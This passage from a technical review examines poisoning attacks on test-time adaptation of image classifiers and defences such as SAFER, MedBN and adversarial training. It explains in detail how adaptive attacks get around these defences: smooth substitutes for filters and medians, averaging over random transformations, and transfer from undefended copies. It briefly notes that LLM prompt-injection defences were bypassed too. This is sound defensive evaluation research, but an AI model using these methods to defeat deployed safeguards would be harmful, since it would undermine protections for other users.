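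The experiment favoured the defences in two ways. The poisoned batches were separate from the benign ones, so the results cover only attacks that act through the model's parameters. The attack algorithm also computed its gradients on unaltered images, so the poison was not optimised to remain effective after augmentation.

CoTTA's results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack did the most damage to TENT but raised CoTTA's error rate only from 63.0% to 63.8%. A simpler attack, which maximises the model's loss on each poisoned image, did not harm TENT but raised CoTTA's error rate to 68.8%. When the attacker concentrated this simpler attack in a short period, CoTTA's error rate rose to 72.4%, which was still lower than an unadapted model's. The simpler attack tends to produce confident wrong predictions, so CoTTA may have skipped its augmentation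 step for some of the poisoned images.

### Sharpness-aware updates

SAR changes how the model takes each step. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss at the current parameters. A sharpness-aware update lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon) .$$

The algorithm first moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours parameter values where small changes have little effect on the loss, so one bad update should do less harm. Each step requires two gradient computations instead of one.

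However, the loss is still entropy, so a model can be stable around parameters that give confident wrong answers, and the procedure does not identify which answers are wrong. It also does not address shared batch statistics.

SAR resisted separate poisoned batches well when the attacker's share was small. Su and colleagues varied that share on CIFAR-10-C, and the table shows the benign error rate under the more harmful of their two attacks.

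| Poisoned share of the stream | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 45.2% | 26.8% |

Without an attack, SAR's error rate was about 19%, so an attacker who controlled a tenth of the stream raised it by only 1 point. SAR did better than EATA, which also filters by entropy but takes ordinary gradient steps. This suggests that the sharpness-aware update helps, but the two methods differ in other ways too. EATA also did better than SAR on CIFAR-100-C, where the worst attacks left both less accurate than an unadapted model.

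### Starting from an adversarially trained model

An operator can also use adversarial training before deployment to make the model harder to disturb. Unlike the previous defences, it is meant to weaken attacks that work through the batch-norm statistics. Wu and colleagues reasoned that the misleading images used in this training also shift those statistics, so the trained model should tolerate such shifts better.

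On ImageNet-C, this stopped most attacks that used 8 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, but most attacks with 32 still succeeded. Adversarially trained models resisted attacks better on smaller images. Attacks with 32 malicious inputs succeeded against them about 60 percentage points less often than against an ordinary model on CIFAR-10-C, and about 70 points less often on CIFAR-100-C.

These tests mostly involved no parameter updates, so they don't show whether adversarial training prevents lasting damage to the parameters.

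Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but adaptation can recover some of the loss. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 88.3% accurate on clean images without adaptation and 93.1% with soft pseudo-labels, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary model. On CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained models remained less accurate than the ordinary one even after adaptation. A defender who switched adaptation off during an attack would also lose the accuracy it had recovered.

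### SAFER: giving more weight to views that agree

CoTTA gives every altered copy of an input the same weight. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, June 2026) proposes SAFER, which is meant to identify which copies are more reliable. Operators can wrap SAFER around an existing method such as TENT without retraining the model.

SAFER uses five views of each image, the original and four randomly altered copies. Each copy goes through up to three operations, such as added noise, a colour change or a rotation, and at least one of them must be a blur or a filter that removes fine detail. This requirement is based on the assumption that small adversarial changes consist mostly of fine detail, so they should be weaker in all four copies and remain strong only in the original.

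SAFER then compares the features that the network extracts from each view. The reliability of view $v$ is its average correlation with the other $N$ views:

$$r_v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u \neq v} \operatorname{corr}\big(z^{(v)}, z^{(u)}\big) .$$

Here $z^{(v)}$ stands for the features of view $v$. SAFER computes the correlation for each feature across the batch, then averages over all features. It sets negative scores to zero, drops the view with the lowest score, and divides the remaining scores by their sum to get the weights.

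Suppose the original scores 0.1 and the four copies score 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 on the four copies, the combined probability is 0.77, whatever the model predicted for the original. TENT then minimises the entropy of this combined prediction, so SAFER affects the model's later behaviour as well as the current answer.

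SAFER uses the same view weights for every image in the batch, so it cannot drop the original view of a malicious image while keeping the original view of a benign one. Sharing the weights may also give an attacker another way to influence other users, since malicious images help determine which view is dropped for every image. All five views still pass through the usual batch normalisation, so malicious images can also still affect other users through the batch statistics.

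Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on PACS, a collection of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. In this transfer attack, the attacker trained a separate model on similar labelled data, used it to compute pixel changes of up to 8/255, and submitted the altered images to the target. The attacker did not take SAFER into account. The table shows accuracy when none or all of the test images were altered.

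| Test style | TENT, 0% | TENT, 100% | TENT with SAFER, 0% | TENT with SAFER, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 83.7% | 5.0% | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Cartoons | 83.5% | 35.6% | 83.1% | 79.2% |
| Photographs | 95.9% | 40.8% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Sketches | 78.3% | 29.9% | 80.3% | 76.3% |

SAFER lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 points without an attack and preserved most of the accuracy under one. The drop was larger on some parts of OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects, where accuracy on unaltered artistic images fell from 56.4% to 51.2%. A variant that gives the original input more weight when the views agree recovered most of that loss. On PACS, however, the variant's average accuracy under full attack was about 64%, about 16 points lower than standard SAFER's.

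Much simpler defences achieve most of the same protection. The next table gives average accuracy over the four PACS styles.

| Method | 0% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| No adaptation, adversarially trained | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| TENT | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| TENT with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| TENT with blur | 85.1% | 58.5% | 37.6% |
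| TENT with a low-pass filter | 83.6% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| TENT with SAFER, equal weights | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| TENT with SAFER, no view dropped | 84.5% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Saving each image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, raised TENT's accuracy under full attack from 27.8% to 75.8%. SAFER added another 4 points, but less than 1 point when half the images were altered. Blurring the images only brought TENT back to the accuracy of a model that never adapts. The agreement weights and the dropped view together account for 3 of SAFER's points under full attack, so most of its benefit comes from transforming the images.

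SAFER also requires more computation. The network must process every view in both the forward and backward passes, so five views take roughly five times the computation of one. Koziak and Guo found that two altered copies provide most of the gain, with about three times the computation of ordinary TENT. JPEG compression needs only one pass through the network, so an operator worried about this kind of attack should probably try it first.

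The figures for MedBN, the median-based normalisation, do not show that SAFER is the better defence against poisoning. Park and colleagues built MedBN to protect unaltered images from a malicious minority in the same batch, but in SAFER's tests the attacker alters the same images on which accuracy is measured. When 100% of the images are altered, there are no benign ones to protect, and at 50% the attacker has already reached the median's breakdown point. The attack in SAFER's tests is also designed to make each altered image fool the classifier, whereas the attacks on MedBN are designed to shift the batch statistics.

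For the same reason, SAFER's results provide little evidence about whether it protects other users. Even the 50% column combines altered and unaltered images in one score. For the frozen model, that score is almost exactly halfway between the other two, as expected when inputs cannot affect one another. TENT scores 3.5 points below its halfway mark and SAFER 1.4 points below. SAFER's smaller gap suggests that it may reduce the harm one input does to another, but a direct test would report accuracy on the unaltered images alone.

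A stronger attack algorithm did not lower SAFER's accuracy when the attacker computed the images on a separate model. On art paintings, accuracy was 73.1% under the usual attack in this comparison and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker accounted for SAFER's random transformations.

### Using several views without sharing a model

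Using several views can also block both routes completely if the model adapts to each input separately. The MEMO method makes altered copies of one image, updates the model so that its average prediction over them becomes more confident, and classifies the image. It then restores the original weights before the next image, so the predictions stay independent.

This independence lowers accuracy, because a single image provides less information about the new conditions than a batch does. In Sójka and colleagues' long-stream tests, MEMO's accuracy averaged 40.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for the unadapted model and 46.4% for test-batch statistics with batches of 64. MEMO therefore achieved a little under half of the gain from test-batch statistics, and it required a separate update for every image.

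## How should a defence be tested against an attacker who knows it?

SAFER kept about 80% accuracy on PACS against an attacker who did not account for the defence. This is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who reads the paper, downloads the code and designs new malicious inputs. Researchers learned to insist on this harder test while studying ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a frozen classifier. Most of their methods carry over to test-time adaptation, but some need changing because the model changes at test time.

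### The strongest attack within a stated threat model

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had argued that they resisted an attacker with full access to the model. New attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The paper defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack.

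The threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that this knowledge should always include how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each input meet both conditions. A fixed entropy threshold is a poor secret because many operators will keep the published value.

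By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often reused an attack built for an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

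The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* still described adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as "limited in scope".

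*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) argues that, given this record, new empirical defences need "a high degree of evidence". Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that none exists. No finite set of attacks can show that, so a good test result means only that a capable attacker tried hard and failed.

A threat model should seldom limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. A live service may be a partial exception, because an attacker who must read other users' inputs before choosing the malicious ones has only until the batch closes. An attacker who prepares inputs in advance has no such deadline.

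### Foreseeing the updated model

To attack a frozen classifier, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Under test-time adaptation, the malicious pixels also change the model. For one batch, let $x$ be the malicious pixels, $s$ the batch-norm statistics, $\theta'$ the parameters after the update and $L$ the loss that the attacker wants to lower on the victim. Then

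$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\frac{ds}{dx} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta'}\frac{d\theta'}{dx}, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta H(\theta, x),$$

where $H$ is the average entropy that the service minimises. The first term is the effect through shared statistics and the second is the effect through the parameter update. The second requires the derivative of a gradient, and it is proportional to the step size $\eta$, so it is usually small for a single batch.

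A tester can keep both terms and differentiate through the update, which works best for one or two steps. Over a longer run, the derivatives of successive steps multiply, so the gradient can vanish or explode. A hundred factors of 0.9 give 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 13,800. Croce and colleagues list this problem and long computation times among the reasons why tests of defences that optimise during use can mislead. The nine defences they studied took 2 to 518 times as long to run as the underlying static model, and an attacker has to repeat that computation at every step of the attack.

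Holding the weights fixed, as in Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack, drops the second term and takes much less computation, but it can't find attacks that build up over many batches. If every poisoned batch moves a parameter by 0.001 in the same direction, 500 batches move it by 0.5. An algorithm that treats the parameter as constant doesn't account for this shift when it chooses the poisoned inputs.

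Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found that recomputing the adapted model after each round and attacking it in the next is still a weak attack. The new images fool the previous model, but submitting them produces a different one. Chen and colleagues looked for inputs that work against a set of models the service might produce. This avoids differentiating through the update and suits an attacker who cannot predict the exact update because other users' inputs affect it.

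A defence against both routes needs a fixed-weight attack for damage within the batch and one of the other two for lasting damage.

### Substitutes for steps without a useful slope

A gradient-based attack stops making progress if the defence contains a step whose gradient is zero or undefined, because the attack has no direction to follow. The defence then looks strong only because the attack failed to find harmful inputs, which may still exist. This is called gradient masking.

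Entropy filters can cause it. With ten classes, EATA drops every input whose entropy is above 0.92. A malicious image with an entropy of 1.00 has no influence on the update, and after a tiny change to its pixels it still has none, so the slope is zero. The attacker can replace the filter's yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(E_0 - H)}} .$$

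With $k$ = 20 and $E_0$ = 0.92, the image gets a weight of 0.17, and lowering its entropy by 0.01 adds about 0.03, so the algorithm can now make progress towards getting the image past the filter. At an entropy of 2.0 the curve is almost flat again, so the attacker should also reward low entropy directly in the loss.

Su and Balogh (2025) tested their own defence, *ATAC*, against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. ATAC protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without updating any weights. It compares an image's features with those of altered copies and corrects them only if a consistency score exceeds 0.85. The adaptive attack replaced this cutoff with a sigmoid and rewarded a high score. Average accuracy on attacked images from six datasets fell from 77% to 7%. The attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer one might have lowered accuracy further.

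Athalye and colleagues describe a general method in which the attacker computes predictions with the real defence but computes gradients with the derivative of a similar, smooth function. Using the smooth function for both works much less well, and sometimes not at all.

A JPEG-compressed image looks much like the original, so the attacker's substitute can simply treat compression as changing nothing, which gives a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues used this method, with averaging where a transformation was random, to defeat five image transformations, including JPEG compression, and brought the strongest to 0% accuracy. JPEG compression did well in SAFER's tests, but it would probably do much worse against an attacker who knew the service used it.

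A median also has zero slope with respect to most of its inputs. Suppose a channel has four benign values, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one malicious value of 10, so the median is 3. Changing the 10 to 9 or 11 leaves the median at 3, so an algorithm that takes small steps finds no effect. But changing the 10 to 0 lowers the median to 2. A real batch of 200 images with 32 × 32 positions each has 204,800 values per channel, and at most two of them determine the median.

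The attacker can keep the true median in the prediction and use the mean's derivative in the gradient, which is 0.2 for each of the five values in the example. Raising a value can never lower a median, so this substitute never has the wrong sign, although it exaggerates how far the median will move. A test of MedBN should include this attack. An ordinary gradient attack can already use the derivative of MedBN's variance, but it may exploit only the variance and leave the median alone.

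### Averaging over randomness

SAFER and CoTTA transform their inputs at random, so the slope that the attacker computes differs from one run to the next. The attacker can average it over $K$ random transformations $t_1, \dots, t_K$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x))\big) .$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the random transformations add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. A single sample has the correct sign 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the average of 16 samples and 98% for the average of 64.

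If a defence transforms its inputs at random, the attacker should draw new transformations at every step. One of the 2018 defences resized each image at random and padded its edges. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on many more patterns computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they reduced the accuracy to zero by sampling from all the patterns. When Koziak and Guo tested SAFER this way, even one random view per step removed most of its protection.

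An attack on a randomised defence may fail because the attack itself is flawed. Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the random choices constant. An attack that still fails is probably not working properly. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

On a shared service, the other inputs in the batch add further randomness. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack in effect averages over them by regrouping its practice images. An attack on one known batch does not need this averaging, but its results do not apply to an attacker who cannot see other users' inputs.

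### Transfer from an undefended copy

If a defence's gradients are hard to use, a tester can also compute the malicious inputs on a copy of the model without the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the copy as similar as possible to the defended model, training it on the same data, and choosing images that fool the copy with high confidence. For MedBN, the natural copy is the same network with ordinary batch normalisation.

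Transfer attacks helped show that thermometer encoding, another of the 2018 defences, was weaker than reported. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against images computed on a different model. A white-box attacker could have submitted those same images, so the designers' attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and their attack lowered the accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

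Query-based attacks compare the model's outputs for many slightly different inputs instead of using gradients. A tester with a local copy can restore the model's original state before each query.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

An attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget can always ignore the extra and repeat the weaker attack. The success of the best attack therefore cannot fall as the attacker gains power. If measured success does fall, the attack algorithm has failed somewhere. This reasoning gives several warning signs:

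- A transfer attack or a query-based attack beats a white-box attack.
- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- Larger pixel changes do not increase success, or an attack without limits still fails.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a published defence, Sabre, that was more accurate against 100 attack steps than against one. The evidence of a failed attack was even clearer for ATAC. When Su and Balogh raised the limit on pixel changes from 4/255 to half of the full range, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81% to 89%. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack that left accuracy at 89% must therefore have failed. Su and Balogh suggest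 that it pushed features directly away from the true class, leaving a direction that ATAC could reverse. An attack that aimed at a chosen wrong class, under the original 4/255 limit, cut accuracy to 35%.

Similar signs appear in work on test-time adaptation, where some attacks have made models more accurate. SoTTA was more accurate with malicious inputs in its stream than without them, and one of Su and colleagues' low-entropy attacks lowered TENT's error rate on CIFAR-100-C from 60.3% to 38.7%.

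The test without limits needs changing for poisoned inputs. An attacker who can alter the victim's own image without limit must eventually succeed, because the image can become anything, but one who controls only other images in the batch may fail even if the attack is sound, and always fails if the model is frozen. The tester should therefore also raise the share of malicious images in the batch. MedBN's guarantee disappears once the attacker controls half the values, so an attack that still fails well beyond that point is probably faulty.

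Some defences hide their gradients without showing any of these signs, so the absence of the signs does not prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat a list of five such signs, published by Athalye and colleagues, as a sufficient test.

### A protocol for poisoned streams

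For defences of test-time adaptation, these principles lead to the following order of work.

1. State the threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the weights, view of other users' inputs and limit on pixel changes. The attacker always knows the defence, but not its future random choices.

2. Vary the malicious share. In batches of 200, shares of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% correspond to 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 inputs. Add one share above half as a check on the attack.

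3. Attack one batch, then attack repeatedly. After a repeated attack, keep measuring on benign batches to see how long the damage lasts. Chen and colleagues also distinguish attackers who must send inputs in the order they arrive from those who can save them up and choose the worst order. They note that earlier tests had considered only the first kind.

4. Write an adaptive objective that covers the whole defence. Tramèr and colleagues ask for a consistent loss, one whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. The entropy of the malicious images is not consistent, because it can keep rising after a filter has begun to drop them. The victim's loss after adaptation is a better choice. Confirm that the attack succeeds against the undefended model and that doubling the number of steps gains nothing.

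5. Report the attack success rate and the benign error rate together, each with its value when there is no attack. A defence can do well on one and badly on the other, as MedBN did on CIFAR-100-C.

6. Measure the cost without an attack, in both accuracy and computation.

7. Compare the result with a model that never adapts, on the same inputs.

If the tester tries several attacks, a victim should count as compromised when any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on victims 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another on victims 3, 4 and 5. Each has a success rate of 30%, but together they compromise five victims, or 50%. The tester has to return the model to the same state before each attack, or earlier attacks will affect the results of later ones.

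Whether TENT makes fewer errors than a frozen model depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues measured an error rate of 19.7% for TENT without an attack and 73.9% under their strongest one, while the frozen model stayed at 43.8%. If the damage ended with the attack, TENT would make fewer errors overall as long as attacks took up less than (43.8 − 19.7)/(73.9 − 19.7), or 44%, of the time. This threshold is lower if the damage outlasts the attack, or if errors chosen by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

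### How precise is a success rate?

With one victim in each batch of 200, a pass through CIFAR-10-C gives 750 trials. For a success rate of 19%, close to MedBN's result in its original tests, the approximate 95% interval is

$$0.19 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{750}} = 0.19 \pm 0.028,$$

or about 16.2% to 21.8%. To narrow the margin to 1 point, a tester would need about 5,900 trials.

The difference between two defences is even less certain. MedBN's 19.2% and the running average's 18.2% differ by 1 point, but with 750 separate trials each, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. Testing both defences on the same victims would usually reduce this margin. If no attack succeeds in 750 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

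These calculations assume independent trials, but trials may not be independent when a model keeps adapting, because one poisoned batch can make the next attack easier. CIFAR-10-C has 50 batches for each of its 15 corruption types. If outcomes within a type had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the margin of error would grow from 2.8 to 6.8 points. A tester should therefore repeat the whole stream with different victims, input orders and random seeds.

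A confidence interval on accuracy doesn't account for the possibility of a better attack, which is often a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. For example, the thermometer encoding defence had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, with a margin of error of less than 1 point, but the next attack lowered its accuracy by 50 points.

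## What happened when these defences met attackers who knew them?

Few defences of test-time adaptation have faced an attack designed around them. MedBN, which normalises with a median, has had the most scrutiny.

### MedBN's own adaptive test

Park and colleagues included an adaptive attack in the paper that introduced MedBN. The attacker had the current weights, the whole batch and its true labels, and wanted one victim input to receive a chosen label. To account for the defence, the researchers added a term to the attack's loss that penalises any gap between the malicious and benign medians:

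$$\big|\operatorname{med}(B_{\text{mal}}) - \operatorname{med}(B_{\text{ben}})\big| .$$

The table gives attack success rates against TENT.

| Normalisation | Ordinary white-box attack | Same attack with the median term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch normalisation | 72.4% | 31.9% |
| MedBN | 18.4% | 7.5% |

Park and colleagues take the 7.5% success rate as further evidence that MedBN is robust. This is weak evidence, because the extra term made the attack less effective, and an attacker who knows about MedBN can leave the term out and succeed 18.4% of the time.

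The results for ordinary batch normalisation, which has no median to evade, support this reading. The term cut the attack's success to 44% of its original level there and to 41% with MedBN, so it weakened the attack by about the same proportion whether or not the defence was present.

The term also works against the attacker's aim. If the malicious and benign values in a channel have the same median, the combined batch has that median too, since half of each group lies on either side of it. An attacker who satisfies the term exactly can't move MedBN's centre and can disturb only its variance. MedBN has no outlier detector, which matching the medians might have helped to evade.

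The ordinary white-box attack has a different weakness because it computes its gradients through MedBN, and a median has zero slope with respect to almost all of its inputs. The 18.4% may therefore also understate what a better attack could do.

### Inputs computed on ordinary batch normalisation

An attacker can get around the median's lack of a usable gradient by computing the malicious inputs on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalisation, then submitting them to the service that uses MedBN. Rifat and colleagues did this in 2025 in an attack designed to reduce general accuracy. They called MedBN "largely ineffective" and plotted the error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C inputs for five adaptation methods, but gave no exact figures.

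Nguyen and Nguyen also tested their trigger attack against MedBN. Their attacker doesn't need to know that the service uses MedBN, and computes everything on the initial model, which has ordinary batch normalisation and is all the attacker has. Averaged across the five adaptation methods, the success rate with the wave-pattern trigger fell from 92% with ordinary batch normalisation to 80% with MedBN, and with the corner patches it fell from 84% to 77%.

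These figures look very different from Park and colleagues' 7.5%, but the experiments had little in common.

| | Park and colleagues | Rifat and colleagues | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chosen label for one victim | More errors for all benign inputs | Chosen label for every input with a trigger |
| Attacker's knowledge | Current weights, whole batch, true labels | Current weights, whole batch | Initial weights only |
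| Gradients computed through | MedBN | Ordinary batch normalisation | Ordinary batch normalisation |
| Largest pixel change | Any valid value | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Malicious share of the batch | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Result against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C | 18.4% success, or 7.5% with the median term | "Largely ineffective" | 72–84% success |

The malicious share is probably the most important difference. MedBN's guarantee requires the attacker to control less than half of the values. Nguyen and Nguyen tested MedBN at exactly half, so their result does not contradict the guarantee. Without MedBN, their attack became less successful as the malicious share fell to 20%. The same would probably happen with MedBN, but they did not report that test. The trigger also gave their attacker some control over the victim's own image, which Park and colleagues' attacker did not have.

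Nguyen and Nguyen attribute MedBN's apparent strength mainly to gradient masking. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same attack using gradients from MedBN and from ordinary batch normalisation, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from masking and how much from the larger share of malicious inputs.

Inputs computed on a mean can also move a median. To see why, suppose the benign values in a channel follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The malicious values have the same spread but are centred on 1, so few of them are extreme.

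| Malicious values | Share of the batch | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1, same spread as benign | 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Centred on 1, same spread as benign | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All equal to 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The median protects well against a few extreme values, but very little against many moderate shifts in the same direction. Small pixel changes are more likely to produce moderate shifts, at least in the early layers. But Park and colleagues found that malicious inputs become outliers in the deeper layers of a network with ordinary batch normalisation, which may be why MedBN still reduced the trigger attack's success by 8 to 12 percentage points.

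An operator should therefore not rely on the 7.5% figure, or assume that an attacker with a small share of the batch will succeed 80% of the time. The most useful missing test is one in which an attacker controls 5% to 20% of the batch, targets one chosen victim, and computes the malicious inputs using ordinary batch normalisation.

### Mixed statistics and sharpness-aware updates

Rifat and colleagues also tested the proposal to mix training statistics into the test batch's statistics. The attacker had the current weights, controlled 20% of each batch and could change pixels by up to 8/255. The table shows the benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C.

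| Weight on training statistics | Test-batch statistics only | TENT | EATA | SAR | SoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no attack | 20.0% | 19.7% | 23.1% | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.0% | 40.2% | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| 0.6 | 36.2% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| 0.8 | 34.2% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 33.7% |

Even a weight of 0.8 removed only 13% to 28% of the error that the attack had added. This small benefit is a stronger objection to the defence than the one Rifat and colleagues raise, which is that the defence is hard to tune because the best weight varies between adaptation methods. Their own results show little of that problem, since a weight of 0.8 performed best, or within 0.04 percentage points of the best, for all five methods.

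Sharpness-aware updates did not help much. SAR and SoTTA both use them, and under attack their error rates were within a percentage point of TENT's. These updates are meant to protect the model from large, noisy gradients, but many of the malicious inputs produced small gradients. Most also had low entropy and so passed the entropy filters.

Rifat and colleagues' result for SoTTA conflicts with earlier work. In Park and colleagues' attack on general accuracy, SoTTA's benign error rate was 20.4%, compared with 31.0% for test-batch statistics alone. In Rifat and colleagues' tests, the two methods had almost equal error rates. SoTTA normalises with averaged statistics from a filtered memory, which should limit the influence of any one batch, and Rifat and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. Another team would need to repeat the test with SoTTA's original code to resolve the conflict.

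### Adversarial training

Adversarially trained models resisted Rifat and colleagues' attack much better. In this white-box test, the attacker computed the malicious inputs on the defended model itself, a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255. A second attack limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, a type of change the model had not been trained to resist.

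For comparison, they attacked a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image to prepare a model for natural corruption. The ranges below cover five adaptation methods.

| Training and attack | Benign error, CIFAR-10-C | Benign error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 16.4–19.2% | 29.3–31.9% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 15.4–19.2% | 41.0–42.1% |
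| Adversarial training, changes up to 8/255 | 17.2–21.4% | 41.9–43.0% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit | 19.0–23.5% | 44.6–46.4% |
| AugMix, no attack | 14.1–16.5% | 27.9–30.2% |
| AugMix, under attack | 22.9–25.0% | 34.3–37.0% |

(The CIFAR-100-C range for changes up to 8/255 leaves out EATA, whose published value of 20.25% is identical to its CIFAR-10-C value and is almost certainly a copying error.)

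On CIFAR-10-C, the attack added about 2 percentage points of error to the adversarially trained model, and about 4 points when it used the unfamiliar type of change. It added 8 to 9 points to the AugMix model. Adversarial training is therefore a reasonable defence of overall accuracy on that dataset.

On CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained model made more errors without an attack than the AugMix model made during one. An operator who cared only about overall accuracy would therefore do better with AugMix, even if every batch contained this attack. The case for adversarial training is also weaker for single victims, since it did not stop most of Wu and colleagues' larger attacks on ImageNet-C.

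### Averaged weights and augmentation

Nguyen and Nguyen ran their trigger attack against CoTTA, which classifies inputs with a slowly changing average of the model's weights. The attack did badly at first. They then applied ordinary alterations such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the malicious images before submitting them.

| Trigger | No attack | Original attack | Altered malicious images |
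|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | 3.1% | 13.6% | 41.4% |
| Corner patches | 2.5% | 13.0% | 41.6% |

This simple change tripled the success rate to 41%, although the researchers had not optimised the attack against the weight average. Their explanation is that augmentation produces malicious gradients that point consistently in one direction, so they build up in the averaged weights, whereas more fragile patterns cancel out. An attacker who simulated CoTTA while designing the inputs might do better.

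Other parts of CoTTA may explain some of these results. Its augmentation could have disrupted the finely tuned pixels in the original attack, while malicious images that had already been altered might have survived it better. Testing weight averaging without CoTTA's other safeguards would separate the two explanations. As with MedBN, the attacker controlled half of each batch, and Nguyen and Nguyen did not report how CoTTA performed when the attacker controlled less.

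CoTTA did much better against the separate poisoned batches that Su and colleagues used, but they did not test an attack that averages over CoTTA's augmentations.

Augmentation during adaptation can also create a weakness. *R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack, Reusing of Incorrect Predictions, that needs no access to the model's weights. It exploits methods that apply random image transformations while adapting, as most recent continual adaptation methods do. The attacker submits inputs that the model already gets wrong, so the stream is no longer representative of benign inputs, and the model gradually collapses. Using a theoretical model, *R.I.P* attributes the collapse to augmentation combined with this biased sampling. An ordinary user could accidentally cause the same problem by repeatedly submitting images that are hard for the model to classify.

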